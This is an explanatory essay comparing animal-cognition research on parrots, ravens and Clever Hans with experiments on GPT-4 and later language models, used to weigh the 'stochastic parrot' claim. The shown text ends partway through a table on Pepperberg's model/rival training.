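# Parrots, GPT-4 and the stochastic parrot claim: what tests of animals and language models can show

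## What the stochastic parrot claim says and how it can be tested

*Stochastic parrot* is a critical name for a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, coined it with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell in a March 2021 paper on the risks of building ever larger models. "Stochastic" means governed by probability, and to parrot is to repeat without understanding. On this view, a language model strings words together according to how they tend to combine in its training text, without reference to what they mean. The phrase soon became standard in arguments over whether AI systems understand anything.

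Researchers had been testing real parrots' understanding for decades by then. The best-known parrot is Alex, an African grey whom the psychologist Irene Pepperberg taught to use English words for objects and their properties. Since 2023, researchers have given related tests to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March of that year, and to its successors. In both cases, the tester sees only behaviour and has to infer the process that produced it. Comparative psychologists, who study cognition across species experimentally, have worked on how to make that inference for more than a century.

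### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (its parameters) that turn an input into an output. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, defined it by the task on which engineers train it: string prediction, or estimating how likely a token is in its context. A token is usually a word or a piece of one. For a passage of n tokens the model computes

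P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. In training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that really came next and adjusts the parameters slightly, so that the real token would have scored higher. It does this over an enormous body of text. To write, the model draws a token from its distribution, adds it to the text and starts again. That draw is the stochastic part.

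Earlier language models did something similar by counting. An n-gram model predicts each word from the few words before it, usually five or fewer, so its text becomes incoherent within a sentence or two. GPT-3, the largest OpenAI model when the 2021 paper appeared, has 175 billion parameters and learned from 570 gigabytes of text. Its transformer design takes in far longer stretches. Counting cannot work at that length, because almost every long stretch of text is new and has no count. The network has to compute its prediction from regularities that many texts share, and much of the dispute over the stochastic parrot claim is about what those regularities amount to.

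A model at this stage only continues text. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. When the writer typed "who was the president in 1880", GPT-2 continued with an invented politician, "the first president ever to resign under fire". On the web, an answer seldom comes right after a fragment like that. Chat assistants answer questions because of later training. In instruction tuning, engineers train the model on requests paired with suitable responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces whole responses, a person or a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring ones more probable. Many recent models also write intermediate reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

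An article in The Argument said that the parrot label fits only the first stage of training. A reader commented that every language model predicts the next token at every stage, and that the later stages merely shift the probabilities. The reader is right about the output step, which never changes. But before reinforcement learning the probabilities estimate what a web page would contain next, and afterwards they reflect what earned a good score. The 2021 definition is based on the training task, so it fits GPT-2 and GPT-3 much better than it fits a 2026 model.

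A vision-language model typically cuts a picture into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers in the same format that the network uses for tokens. Engineers train the model on pictures together with text about them, so it learns to associate the word "dog" with pictures of dogs as well as with other words.

### The 2021 passage

The famous sentence comes late in the paper, in a discussion of why people find machine text coherent. When people talk, they share common ground and know that they share it, they intend to communicate something, and they keep track of what the other person has in mind. Readers rely on the same habits even when the writer is a stranger, and form a partial picture of who wrote the words and why. They do this with machine text too, so Bender and colleagues concluded that its coherence is "in the eye of the beholder".

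"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model produces text without communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. The paper describes a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using statistics on which forms tend to go together but "without any reference to meaning".

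The stochastic parrot claim combines three claims, and one can be true while another is false. *Recombination* is the claim that the output is rearranged training text. *No reference* is the claim that the words connect to nothing outside text. *No model* is the claim that the system represents neither the world the words describe nor the reader's mind. A system could recombine old phrases and still track a situation accurately. It could also produce new sentences without connecting their words to anything outside text.

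The three claims are not equally well supported. For *no model*, the paper argued that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, so the generated text cannot rest on a model of one. This leaves open what a network might build internally because it helps prediction. For example, a record of who was in the room helps in predicting the next line of a detective story, and the content of the training data doesn't settle whether training leads a network to keep such a record. For *no reference*, the paper relied on an earlier argument by Bender and Alexander Koller, discussed below.

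The claim that language models lack communicative intent is harder to test. In a footnote, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" suggests distinguishing intent from mere steering of the output by asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what the system produces. Accountability is a social and legal arrangement, so no score on a test of counting or memory could establish it or rule it out.

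### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller's 2020 paper "Climbing towards NLU" (natural language understanding) centres on a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and after listening for a long time it can predict how B will reply to A. O then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

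This works for small talk. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, O can reply with the kind of vague praise that followed earlier inventions, and A will interpret it as meaningful. Then a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. O has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it cannot work out what would help, and the deception fails.

The story relies on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use it to convey. Intents concern something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants opened. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. Training text supplies only the expressions, and Bender and Koller argued that nobody can learn a relation from one side of it alone. They likewise argued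 that a model trained on every well-formed Java program on the web, but on no record of what any program does when it runs, could not learn to run one.

The argument depends on that last step, from one side of the relation to the other. The step is open to doubt because expressions carry traces of what they are about. People write about the world, and the world shapes which sentences they write, so a large enough body of text about towns and journeys contains a good deal of geography. Experimenters can check whether a system recovers such structure. Whether a system that does so has acquired meaning depends on which theory of understanding one accepts.

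In an appendix, Bender and Koller had GPT-2 complete the phrase "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they also predicted that the task would be beyond "any pure LM", a model trained on text alone. They were wrong, since GPT-3, which OpenAI described in the same year, completed such sums easily and could do two-digit additions too. A defender can reply that completing the sum never required meaning, because "three plus five equals eight" is a common string of words. If so, the sum was a poor test of meaning when Bender and Koller proposed it, and the defender has still not named a good one.

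The thought experiment works only because the bear emergency is new to the octopus, O, which had listened to two people who never mentioned bears. A web-trained model's training data includes many pages on wild animals and improvised weapons. Its sensible advice to A would show little about understanding, since it could copy that advice from those pages. A test of a language model inspired by the thought experiment is therefore informative only if the situation is new to the model.

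### What the phrase has come to mean

Bender returned to the phrase in *Stochastic Parrots* (May 2026), explaining that it describes what language models are and was never an empirical hypothesis to be tested. The word "parrot" in it comes from the verb "to parrot" and implies no theory about birds. She also allowed that models trained on both images and text may meet the 2020 definition of understanding, though only thinly, because they map words to something outside language.

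Parts of this description can be tested. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) says that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when language models do well on comprehension tests. It cites studies in which researchers removed accidental cues from the test items to see whether the models had been relying on them. If a drop in score after the cues are removed supports the description, a model that keeps its score must count against it. The remark about images is cautiously worded but important, because it makes *no reference* depend on the training data. The claim then holds for GPT-3 and is at best a matter of degree for a vision-language model.

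Margaret Mitchell, in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026), emphasizes that the phrase was meant to name the error of inferring intelligence from fluent language, which people make because they associate the two. In her account, a parroting model reproduces smaller spans of text according to how probable they are as continuations, rather than playing back whole texts. Her warning about fluency is sound whatever models can do, for the same reason that a confident voice is weak evidence of a correct answer. But it doesn't support the inference that a fluent model lacks understanding.

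Bender has at times made a much stronger claim. In a lecture at Harvey Mudd College in November 2024, according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to consulting a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers. Taken literally, this is the easiest version of the claim to refute, since random answers would score at chance and language models score far above that on many tests. A milder reading is that nothing in the process selects answers for being true, and that true answers come out because true sentences are common in the training text. On this reading, a stochastic parrot can score very well if the questions resemble what people have already written.

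Critics of the phrase have replied that it combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. One is that a language model is a table of odds for the next word given the last few, which is false of every transformer. Another is that apparent reasoning will break down on unfamiliar material, an empirical claim that has become less plausible as models have improved. Other claims cannot be tested by performance, for instance that using language requires being answerable for what one says, or that understanding requires consciousness. People may hold such a view, but they cannot cite a model's mistakes as evidence for it, since flawless answers would not count against it.

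The other complaint is about using "parrot" to mean a mindless mimic. Irene Pepperberg made it in *The Other AI*, after nearly fifty years of work on what parrots can do. She accepted that some parrots do not use speech meaningfully, and that much depends on a bird's training and its contact with people. But she noted that even birds without rigorous training often connect particular phrases with particular events. She added that parrots and crows have brain regions for intelligence that match those of great apes in relative size and density of neurons.

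Bender's point about the verb answers the charge of insult but does not address what Pepperberg's objection implies for testing. An animal that plainly copies sounds may also use them to refer to things, so evidence of copying does not settle whether the animal is referring to anything. The same caution applies to machines, though Pepperberg did not quite extend it to them. She described language models as programs that store nearly everything they can access and pick the next word by how often a pattern occurs in memory, which is closer to an n-gram model than to a transformer.

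### What an experiment could contradict

The *recombination* claim has a weak form and a strong one. The weak form is that every word and most short phrases in a model's output also occur in its training text. This is true, but it is equally true of anyone who has learned a language from other people. The strong form is that a model does well only where its training text contains the answer or something close to it. This predicts that performance will fall sharply on problems unlike any in the training text, and a correct solution to such a problem would contradict the strong form.

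For *no reference*, what a test can show depends on the kind of model. A model that takes only text cannot point at anything, so an experimenter can at most test whether it relates words to each other correctly. A model that is given a camera or a picture can be tested on whether it correctly labels an object it has not encountered before, and whether its answer matches the picture when the picture shows something unusual. If the model ignored the image and gave the usual answer, that would support the claim. Success would contradict the claim for that model, though it would not persuade a critic who thinks reference requires a body or a social life.

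*No model* is the claim that tests could most easily refute. A system that keeps no record of the situation under discussion should make mistakes when the situation changes in a way that the usual phrasing does not reveal, such as when someone hides a coin in one of two containers and then swaps them. A system with no model of the reader should fail to allow for what a particular reader does not know. Experimenters can create as many of these cases as they need. Failure is weaker evidence than success here, because a system with a usable model of the situation may still misread the question or lose its place in a long text.

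### Tools from comparative psychology

Researchers who study animals have met most of these difficulties before. In *Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) urged AI researchers to adopt the methods of animal research. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell did the same in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her December 2025 lecture at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

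Her leading example is Clever Hans, a German horse that became famous in 1904 for doing sums, telling the time and identifying composers, all by tapping a hoof. Observers suspected a hoax, but Hans could perform with his trainer away, and an official inquiry concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. He had been using small changes in the questioner's expression as cues to stop tapping. People made these changes without knowing it, and Pfungst could not suppress his own even when he tried.

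A language model can't see the tester's face, but the tester can still give the answer away. A question may be worded so that only one reply sounds natural. Asking "are you sure?" only after wrong answers tells the model which answers to change. Trying several phrasings and reporting only the best result also lets the tester's knowledge of the right answer influence the score. Testers can prevent these problems by fixing the wording in advance, treating right and wrong answers alike, and having someone score the replies without knowing which subject produced them. If a subject still succeeds under these controls, its success doesn't come from the questioner's knowledge.

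Test material can also contain unintended cues. Melanie Mitchell describes a 2007 study in which babies watched a wooden shape struggle up a hill. One puppet helped it and another pushed it down, and nearly all the babies then reached for the helper. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, and only in the helping scenes, so the babies could have been choosing by the bounce rather than the help. When the researchers moved the bounce, the babies' preference moved with it. The original team disputed that result in 2015, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. A test for language models can have the same flaw if, for example, the correct option is usually the longest.

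The simplest control is the chance level, the score a subject would get by guessing. A parrot that guesses between two objects on each of 20 trials will get 15 or more right about 2 per cent of the time, so 15 correct is fair evidence that it is doing something other than guessing, though we can't tell what from the score alone. For a language model, the guessing rate is often the wrong baseline, because a model may favour the first option offered or whatever answer is most common in ordinary text. Always answering "yes" scores 70 per cent on a test where "yes" is right 70 per cent of the time. A useful baseline is the score of the best strategy that ignores what is being tested, such as the picture or the last change in the story.

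In a transfer test, the experimenter trains the subject on one set of items and tests it on others that follow the same rule but look different, so memorised answers no longer help. For example, a bird that has learned to choose the odd one out among coloured blocks might be tested with keys. The first trial with each new item matters most, because once the bird has been rewarded for a choice, it may have begun to learn that item's answer. It can do this quickly and without grasping the rule through associative learning, in which a subject comes to connect one stimulus or action with another.

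A language model's parameters normally stay fixed during testing, but earlier questions and corrections remain in the session's text and can change later answers. The equivalent of an animal's first trial is therefore a new session with no feedback. Models are easier to test than birds in this respect, because an experimenter can repeat the same first trial a thousand times and measure how much the answers vary, while a bird has only one first trial per item.

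It is harder to ensure that a test is new to a language model than to a parrot. Pepperberg could know what Alex's trainers had shown him, but nobody can list everything in a model's training data, and published tests are on the web. *Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in that data, and it can let a model pass a test by recalling the answers. Searching the data for exact copies does not rule this problem out, because a model may also fill in an answer from similar questions and answers, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. Experimenters respond by writing new items after the model's training has ended, keeping items secret, or altering familiar ones.

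Melanie Mitchell and Martha Lewis took the last course, using letter puzzles. For example, if abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to? A 2023 study had found that GPT-3 matched or beat people on tests of analogy that included such puzzles. Mitchell and Lewis then used an invented alphabet, with some letters out of order or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and the later GPT models in the study did substantially worse. For those models, the result supports the strong form of *recombination*. However, an altered puzzle may be harder for a reason unrelated to analogy, such as the need to keep track of an unfamiliar alphabet's order, so a fair test has to check that skill separately.

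When two explanations remain after the controls are in place, comparative psychologists have traditionally turned to Morgan's canon. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in the 1890s that one should not credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain its behaviour. In practice, the lower explanation has usually been associative learning. A tester who applied the canon to a language model would favour memorised text, or a cue in the question, over understanding as the explanation for its answers.

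Many philosophers now reject the rule, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*. It is often unclear which of two processes is simpler, and one can be simpler in some ways but more complex in others. Always preferring the lower explanation also risks missing abilities that an animal has. Some scholars instead read Morgan as making a point about evolution, that higher faculties should be rarer in nature because they develop out of lower ones.

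On that reading, the canon loses its justification when applied to a language model, which has no ancestors in the relevant sense. Simplicity is no better guide. A procedure for adding numbers takes up less space than a list of all the sums up to a million, so for arithmetic the rule is arguably a simpler hypothesis than memorisation. The reason to suspect a model of giving memorised answers is that its training data contains so many human answers. That suspicion should be strong for famous puzzles and weaker for newly written problems.

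The comparative psychologist Alex Taylor and colleagues, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, recommend looking beyond success or failure to the whole pattern of errors, limits and biases that a given process would produce, which they call its signature. Melanie Mitchell's group took a similar approach with OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and two other models of its generation. The puzzles showed coloured grids changing according to a hidden rule, and the researchers asked for both the rule and the finished grid. When people got the grid right, they also stated the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for the models. In the remaining cases, the models gave a rule that was wrong or that missed the point of the puzzle.

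## What GPT-4 was shown to do in 2023

In November 2023, Quentin Feuillade-Montixi and Pierre Peigné argued that the stochastic parrot claim no longer fitted the best language models. They had found that people debating the claim usually drew their examples from GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous model. They tested GPT-4 instead, and in several cases showed GPT-3.5's answer beside GPT-4's. They argued mainly against *no model*, and offered four kinds of behaviour as evidence.

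### Four kinds of evidence

The first was drawing. The SVG format describes a picture in code, so a blue circle becomes a line of text giving its shape, position, radius and colour. GPT-4 could write SVG code for a dog and add black spots on request. It could also identify objects from their SVG code. Feuillade-Montixi had GPT-4 generate drawings, edited the code by hand so that it was less likely to match the training data, and asked GPT-4 what the code showed. It correctly named all of about 15 simple objects, including a car and a fountain pen. It did less well on four complex ones, mistaking a desk lamp for a street light.

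To name an object from coordinates, a system has to relate the numbers to a shape, so this is some evidence that text can carry information about how things look. It is weaker evidence against *no reference*. SVG files on the web often contain a title or label for what they draw, which gives a model pairs of words and shapes within text. GPT-4 may also have recognised its own drawing habits. Feuillade-Montixi used the June 2023 version, believing it had never been trained on images, but OpenAI had announced GPT-4 as a model that accepts images, so its training may have included them.

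The second kind of evidence came from questions that joined things that had probably never met in a training text, such as how big a gorilla would have to be to fling a car into space, or how many parrots it would take to make a noise audible 500 kilometres away. GPT-4 worked through such problems step by step, and gave a close value for the cube root of 3.11 million (about 146). No stored answer could explain this. But the web is full of rough estimates made the same way, by looking up a few quantities, applying a textbook formula and dividing. The results count against *recombination* in the sense of copying answers, but much less against the recombination of methods. The paper acknowledged that GPT-4 might have trained on many similar problems.

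The third kind concerned understanding other people's minds. Most tests of this ability describe a situation and ask what a character will do or think next. Feuillade-Montixi and Peigné instead described what a character had done and asked why, because they reasoned that a subject might understand minds well and still predict badly. GPT-4 solved a puzzle of this type that only 5 of 13 people solved. The method was less new than they thought, since the Strange Stories test, which psychologists have used since 1994, also asks why a character said something. Explanations are also harder to score than predictions, because several may fit the same behaviour and the scorer has to decide which to accept.

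They also gave GPT-4's image-reading version a test of judging people's emotions from photographs of their eyes. The model scored 25 out of 37, and Feuillade-Montixi scored 24. The usual version of the test offers four words per photograph, so guessing would get about 9 right. Both clearly did better than that, but one person and one run of a model are too few to show which is better.

Finally, they told GPT-4 short stories in which physical events had unstated consequences. In one, GPT-4 had to work out where a tennis ball had ended up. In another, wind spoiled a day at the beach, and GPT-4 took the wind's effects into account without being asked about them. Feuillade-Montixi ran each scenario at least ten times, and GPT-4 succeeded every time. A model that was right only three times in four would get ten out of ten about 6 per cent of the time, so GPT-4 was probably reliable on these stories.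 However, ten runs of one story still count as one test item, so they show that GPT-4's answer was stable but give little evidence of how it would do on a different story.

### Objections to the argument

Readers who commented on the argument raised the problem of contamination. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 had trained on, and one reader thought it plausible that OpenAI had added questions put to earlier models, perhaps with answers written by people. Selection was also a problem, because the authors wrote the scenarios themselves and published the most interesting ones. They said they had not hidden failures, but when researchers hope for success on a test, someone else needs to write the items.

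Another reader argued that the evidence did not address the stochastic parrot claim, because the researchers who coined the phrase already knew that models could make pictures, do sums and discuss stories. Someone who believes the claim could accept every result and call it skilful imitation, but could not then cite GPT-3.5's wrong answers as evidence for the claim.

A subtler objection was that, although GPT-4 must contain something that tracks the ball, readers might be supplying the understanding when they interpret its words. Similarly, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that one could read chess moves off a waterfall, given a complicated enough code for translating the water's motion, but the code would then be playing the chess. The objection has some force for a long, vague explanation of someone's motives, but very little when the answer is a location that anyone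 can check.

### Which predictions of 2020 had failed

In the same discussion, the essayist Gwern Branwen and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed about the paper that introduced the octopus. Branwen argued that it had made many testable predictions and that models had quickly falsified them. Greenblatt thought only one had failed, the prediction about "three plus five equals".

They disagreed about the coconut catapult, which the octopus could not build because it did not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. Branwen replied that engineers had since connected text-only models to cameras and robots, and that the models' internal representations of words already corresponded to pictures far better than chance. He also objected that the question about the bear had no right answer, because one should fight back against one kind of bear and play dead for another. Language models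 gave the correct advice when told which kind it was.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, also imagined a model trained on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs. They predicted that it could not say how many dogs in a picture were jumping. Greenblatt thought this was clearly true and Branwen called it false, though Greenblatt then explained that he meant a single network that had never been trained on pictures and text together. The two also differed over the model trained only on Java code. Greenblatt expected it to fail at running programs but thought the point uninteresting, while Branwen wanted to know whether the code included comments, which often give examples of inputs and outputs.

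Greenblatt has the better reading of the text. Each thought experiment restricts what the learner has seen, and the systems that Branwen cited had learned from paired words and pictures or from a robot's experience. We can also infer little about GPT-4 from the surviving predictions, because its training was far broader than the thought experiments allow. Bender and Koller did name one result that would seem to contradict their conclusion: accurate translation by a system that had learned each language from separate texts, with no translated examples. But they added that this might instead show that translation doesn't require understanding, so the result could not have settled the matter.

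### The reversal curse

Peigné added a finding that seemed to favour the other side. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot produce "B is A". They invented celebrities, so that no model's earlier training data could have included them, and further trained GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of…") and 30 with the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all in the same order. The training data also included other facts in both orders, to teach the model that such statements can be reversed.

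Given a description, the largest GPT-3 supplied the right name 96.7 per cent of the time for facts it had learned with the description first, but never for facts it had learned with the name first. For the latter, it did not even rate the correct name as more probable than a random one, so it was not close to the right answer.

The researchers asked GPT-4 about real people. It could name a parent of a popular celebrity 79 per cent of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they asked for the child of each parent, it answered correctly in only 33 per cent of cases, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as success. For example, GPT-4 named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name him as her son. This result is less certain because the training data is unknown and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid questions about private individuals.

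One reader called the reversal curse a textbook case of a stochastic parrot. Peigné thought it reflected how GPT-4 stores facts. He pointed out that GPT-4 easily reverses a statement when it is in the conversation, and Berglund and colleagues found the same.

Later work supports the storage explanation. Training a model on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" makes her name more likely after his, but doesn't require the model to predict his name from hers. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified transformer trained on one direction only, the part of the weight matrix that would hold the reverse fact stays at zero. In controlled experiments, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) finds that exposure to both orders nearly removes the gap, and traces the failure to left-to-right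 training rather than to trouble with inverse relations.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, considerably reduced the reversal curse by training models on each text twice, once with the words in reverse order but names kept intact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined what such a remedy does inside small models. They hid parts of each fact during training and made the model fill them in. Reverse recall improved, but fell to zero if the training never required the model to supply the first name. Inside the network, a fact and its reverse remained far apart, which suggests that the model had learned the reverse as a separate fact instead of learning one fact it could use in both directions.

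This is good evidence for something close to the strong form of *recombination*, but only for facts that a model learns in training. Those facts stay tied to the order in which they appeared in the text. People also find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards, though nobody has found a human gap as large as 96.7 per cent against zero. The curse is not evidence for *no model*, because the same systems handle the same relation correctly when both names are in the prompt.

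### Theory of mind from GPT-4 to GPT-5

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and wishes to others. In the classic test, the false-belief task, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves the cat to a box, and the subject has to say where John will look for it. To pass, the subject must distinguish where John believes the cat is from where it actually is.

The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the main GPT-4 results. The psychologist Michal Kosinski tested GPT-4 on forty new false-belief tasks, written by a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis. He reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. In a larger set of tests from the same year, GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and outperformed them at understanding irony and other non-literal remarks.

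Kosinski had earlier credited GPT-3.5 with the theory-of-mind ability of a nine-year-old. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed Kosinski's stories one detail at a time. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would believe the label. It wrongly predicted the same when the bag was transparent, when Sam could not read, and when she had filled the bag herself. Irrelevant details could also change its answers. With the transparent bag, an extra space between two sentences changed what it predicted Sam would enjoy eating.

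Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh many successes. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplications and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised a table. Kosinski had argued that we must either accept that models have theory of mind or discard the tests that psychologists use on children. Ullman rejected this choice because we have other reasons to think that children reason about beliefs, so a pass is stronger evidence of such reasoning in a child than in a machine that may have reached the answer another way.

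As with the altered letter puzzles, a model may fail for a reason unrelated to theory of mind. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the transparent-container story step by step in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. They found that models often missed the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it.

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories on Ullman's principles for models that produce a chain of thought. On the standard tests these models were close to perfect. The table compares GPT-3.5's answers to the original altered stories with two newer models' scores on the new ones, where 1 is full marks.

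| Change to the story | GPT-3.5: probability of the wrong belief | Claude, with reasoning | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled container is transparent | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| Character cannot read | 98% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Trusted friend reveals the contents | 97% | 1 | 1 |
| Character filled and labelled it herself | 87% | 1 | 0.75 |
| Object moves between transparent containers | 94% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Object is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 0 | 0 |
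| Character hears of the move by phone | 97% | 1 | 1 |

de Haan and colleagues suggested that the two hard changes require picturing the scene. But the models coped with a see-through box in the label story, which stated that one could see what was inside. The wording of the hard items is a likelier culprit. In Ullman's version of the "on" story, John looks around the room before the question. The new version leaves that sentence out and ends by stating that the character does not know what happened while he was away. "Where will he look?" can then mean "Where will he expect it to be as he walks in?", and the models' answer is reasonable. Without human scores on these items, it is hard to call the answers failures.

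Even so, some models apply the familiar pattern too readily. Claude's reasoning on the "on" story included the remark that it was "a classic false belief task". In benchmark results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce, the score of OpenAI's o3-mini on false-belief questions rose from 62.5 to 99.5 per cent as it reasoned for longer, but its score on questions where the character's belief was true fell from 65.5 to 28.5 per cent. A subject that assumes everyone is mistaken will do well on the first set and fail the second, so a good test needs both. The larger o1 did not get worse with longer reasoning, though it too did poorly on true beliefs.

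Tests that require action are harder to pass by recognising a story. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) set false-belief tasks that required planning. The differences it reported imply that GPT-5 succeeded about 80 per cent of the time and people about 55 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not differ significantly from people, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 did worse.

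In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models from 2025 play repeated games against a program that adapted to their choices. In one game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while the employer chooses whether to inspect. GPT-4.1 earned much less than people did, but caught up when prompted to predict the opponent's move before choosing its own. GPT-5 matched people without that help, and outscored them at a disguised version of rock-paper-scissors, in which it adjusted to opponents that reasoned more or less deeply. The blanket claim that a language model cannot represent another player's likely thinking is now hard to defend for these models.

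A good score does not mean that a model thinks as people do. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 models with people on 258 psychology experiments, some of them on theory of mind. It measured how closely the models' pattern of answers matched people's, not how many answers were correct. On text, the best models accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in people's average answers. The figure was 93 per cent when one half of the human participants was used to predict the other half's answers.

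*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study that provides more direct evidence, from inside two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The researchers trained linear probes, simple formulas that read information from a network's internal activity, on false-belief stories. The probes could separately recover what the character believed and what was true. When the researchers shifted the activity along the directions the probes had found, the models' answers changed, even on other kinds of theory-of-mind task. This contradicts *no model* for those systems on those stories. It also largely answers the waterfall objection, because a linear probe is far too simple to work out the beliefs itself.

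Ullman's transparent bag has a close counterpart in research on ravens, which hide food and steal one another's stores. Ravens finish hiding food faster when another raven is watching, and return less often to improve the hiding place. They might be reacting only to seeing a rival or the direction of its gaze. Bugnyar (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, removed those cues. The birds first learned to watch through a peephole as someone hid food. Later each bird hid food beside an open peephole while a loudspeaker played raven sounds from the empty room next door. The ravens behaved as though a rival could see them.

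Each raven had only two peephole trials, which left little time to learn the answer by reward. A sceptic can still say that the ravens treated the peephole as a small window and had already learned what to do near open windows. Researchers have had the same argument about scrub jays, which move their hidden food after another bird has watched them hide it. The ravens could not have learned the answer from an account of the experiment, but a language model that solves the transparent-bag story in 2026 may have been trained on Ullman's paper. The model's success therefore needs support from new stories, true-belief controls or probes to be as strong evidence as the ravens' two trials.

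## Whether words refer to things: Alex's labels and text-only training

However well ravens keep track of what a rival can see, they have no words, so testing *no reference* requires an animal that has learned some. Pepperberg began teaching Alex in 1977, when most scientists dismissed parrots as mindless mimics. She reports in *A Review of the Model/Rival (M/R) Technique for Training Interspecies Communication* (2021) that he eventually had labels for more than 100 objects, seven colours, five shapes and some numbers. According to *Age and Species Comparisons of Visual Mental Manipulation Ability*, his successor, Griffin, came from a breeder at seven and a half weeks old and has taken part in studies of labelling and reasoning ever since.

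A label can be associated with an object without referring to it. In *Nonhuman and Nonhuman-Human Communication*, Pepperberg (2021) takes this distinction from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. A red button that delivers food is associated with food but doesn't refer to it, whereas "blue" refers to a colour whether the speaker is thinking of a berry, a pansy or a cartoon character. Pepperberg looks for signs of reference such as using a label for new examples, asking for things that are out of sight, and knowing which question a label answers. She accepts that all reference begins as association, that it is often unclear when one becomes the other, and that an animal's first label probably means little more than "gimme".

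### Model/rival training

Earlier experimenters had tried to teach birds to talk by feeding them when they were hungry and said the right word. Since every word led to food, the birds used them all as requests for food, and learned few of them. In 1975 the ethologist Dietmar Todt tried a more social method, in which one person trained the parrot while a second gave model answers and competed for the trainer's attention. The birds picked up new phrases, usually within three to six days, but the phrases meant nothing to them and each bird replied only to its own trainer.

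Pepperberg kept the model and rival but changed what the bird saw them do. To teach "cork", a trainer holds up a cork that the parrot has already shown interest in and asks a second person, "What's here?" The second person says "cork" and gets praise and the cork. Sometimes the second person deliberately gives a wrong or mumbled answer, and the trainer scolds, hides the cork and asks for another try. After a few rounds the two people swap roles, so the parrot sees that anyone can ask or answer. Then both question the parrot, who at first gets the cork for a rough attempt and later has to speak more clearly.

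The reward for saying "cork" is a cork, so the only thing that reliably follows the word is the thing it names. But this makes naming something the same act as asking for it. Pepperberg also taught her birds to say "I want" followed by a label, so a parrot could name a dull object such as a key, toss it away and ask for a nut.

Pepperberg and her students removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered. They taught the young parrots Alo and Kyaaro some labels by the full method and others by a reduced one. In the audiotape experiment, each bird heard on tape the labels that live trainers taught the other, so differences in difficulty between the words could not explain the result.

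| Training | Bird | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full model/rival method | All | Learned the labels, usually in about 20 sessions |
| Audiotapes of training sessions | Alo, Kyaaro | Learned nothing |
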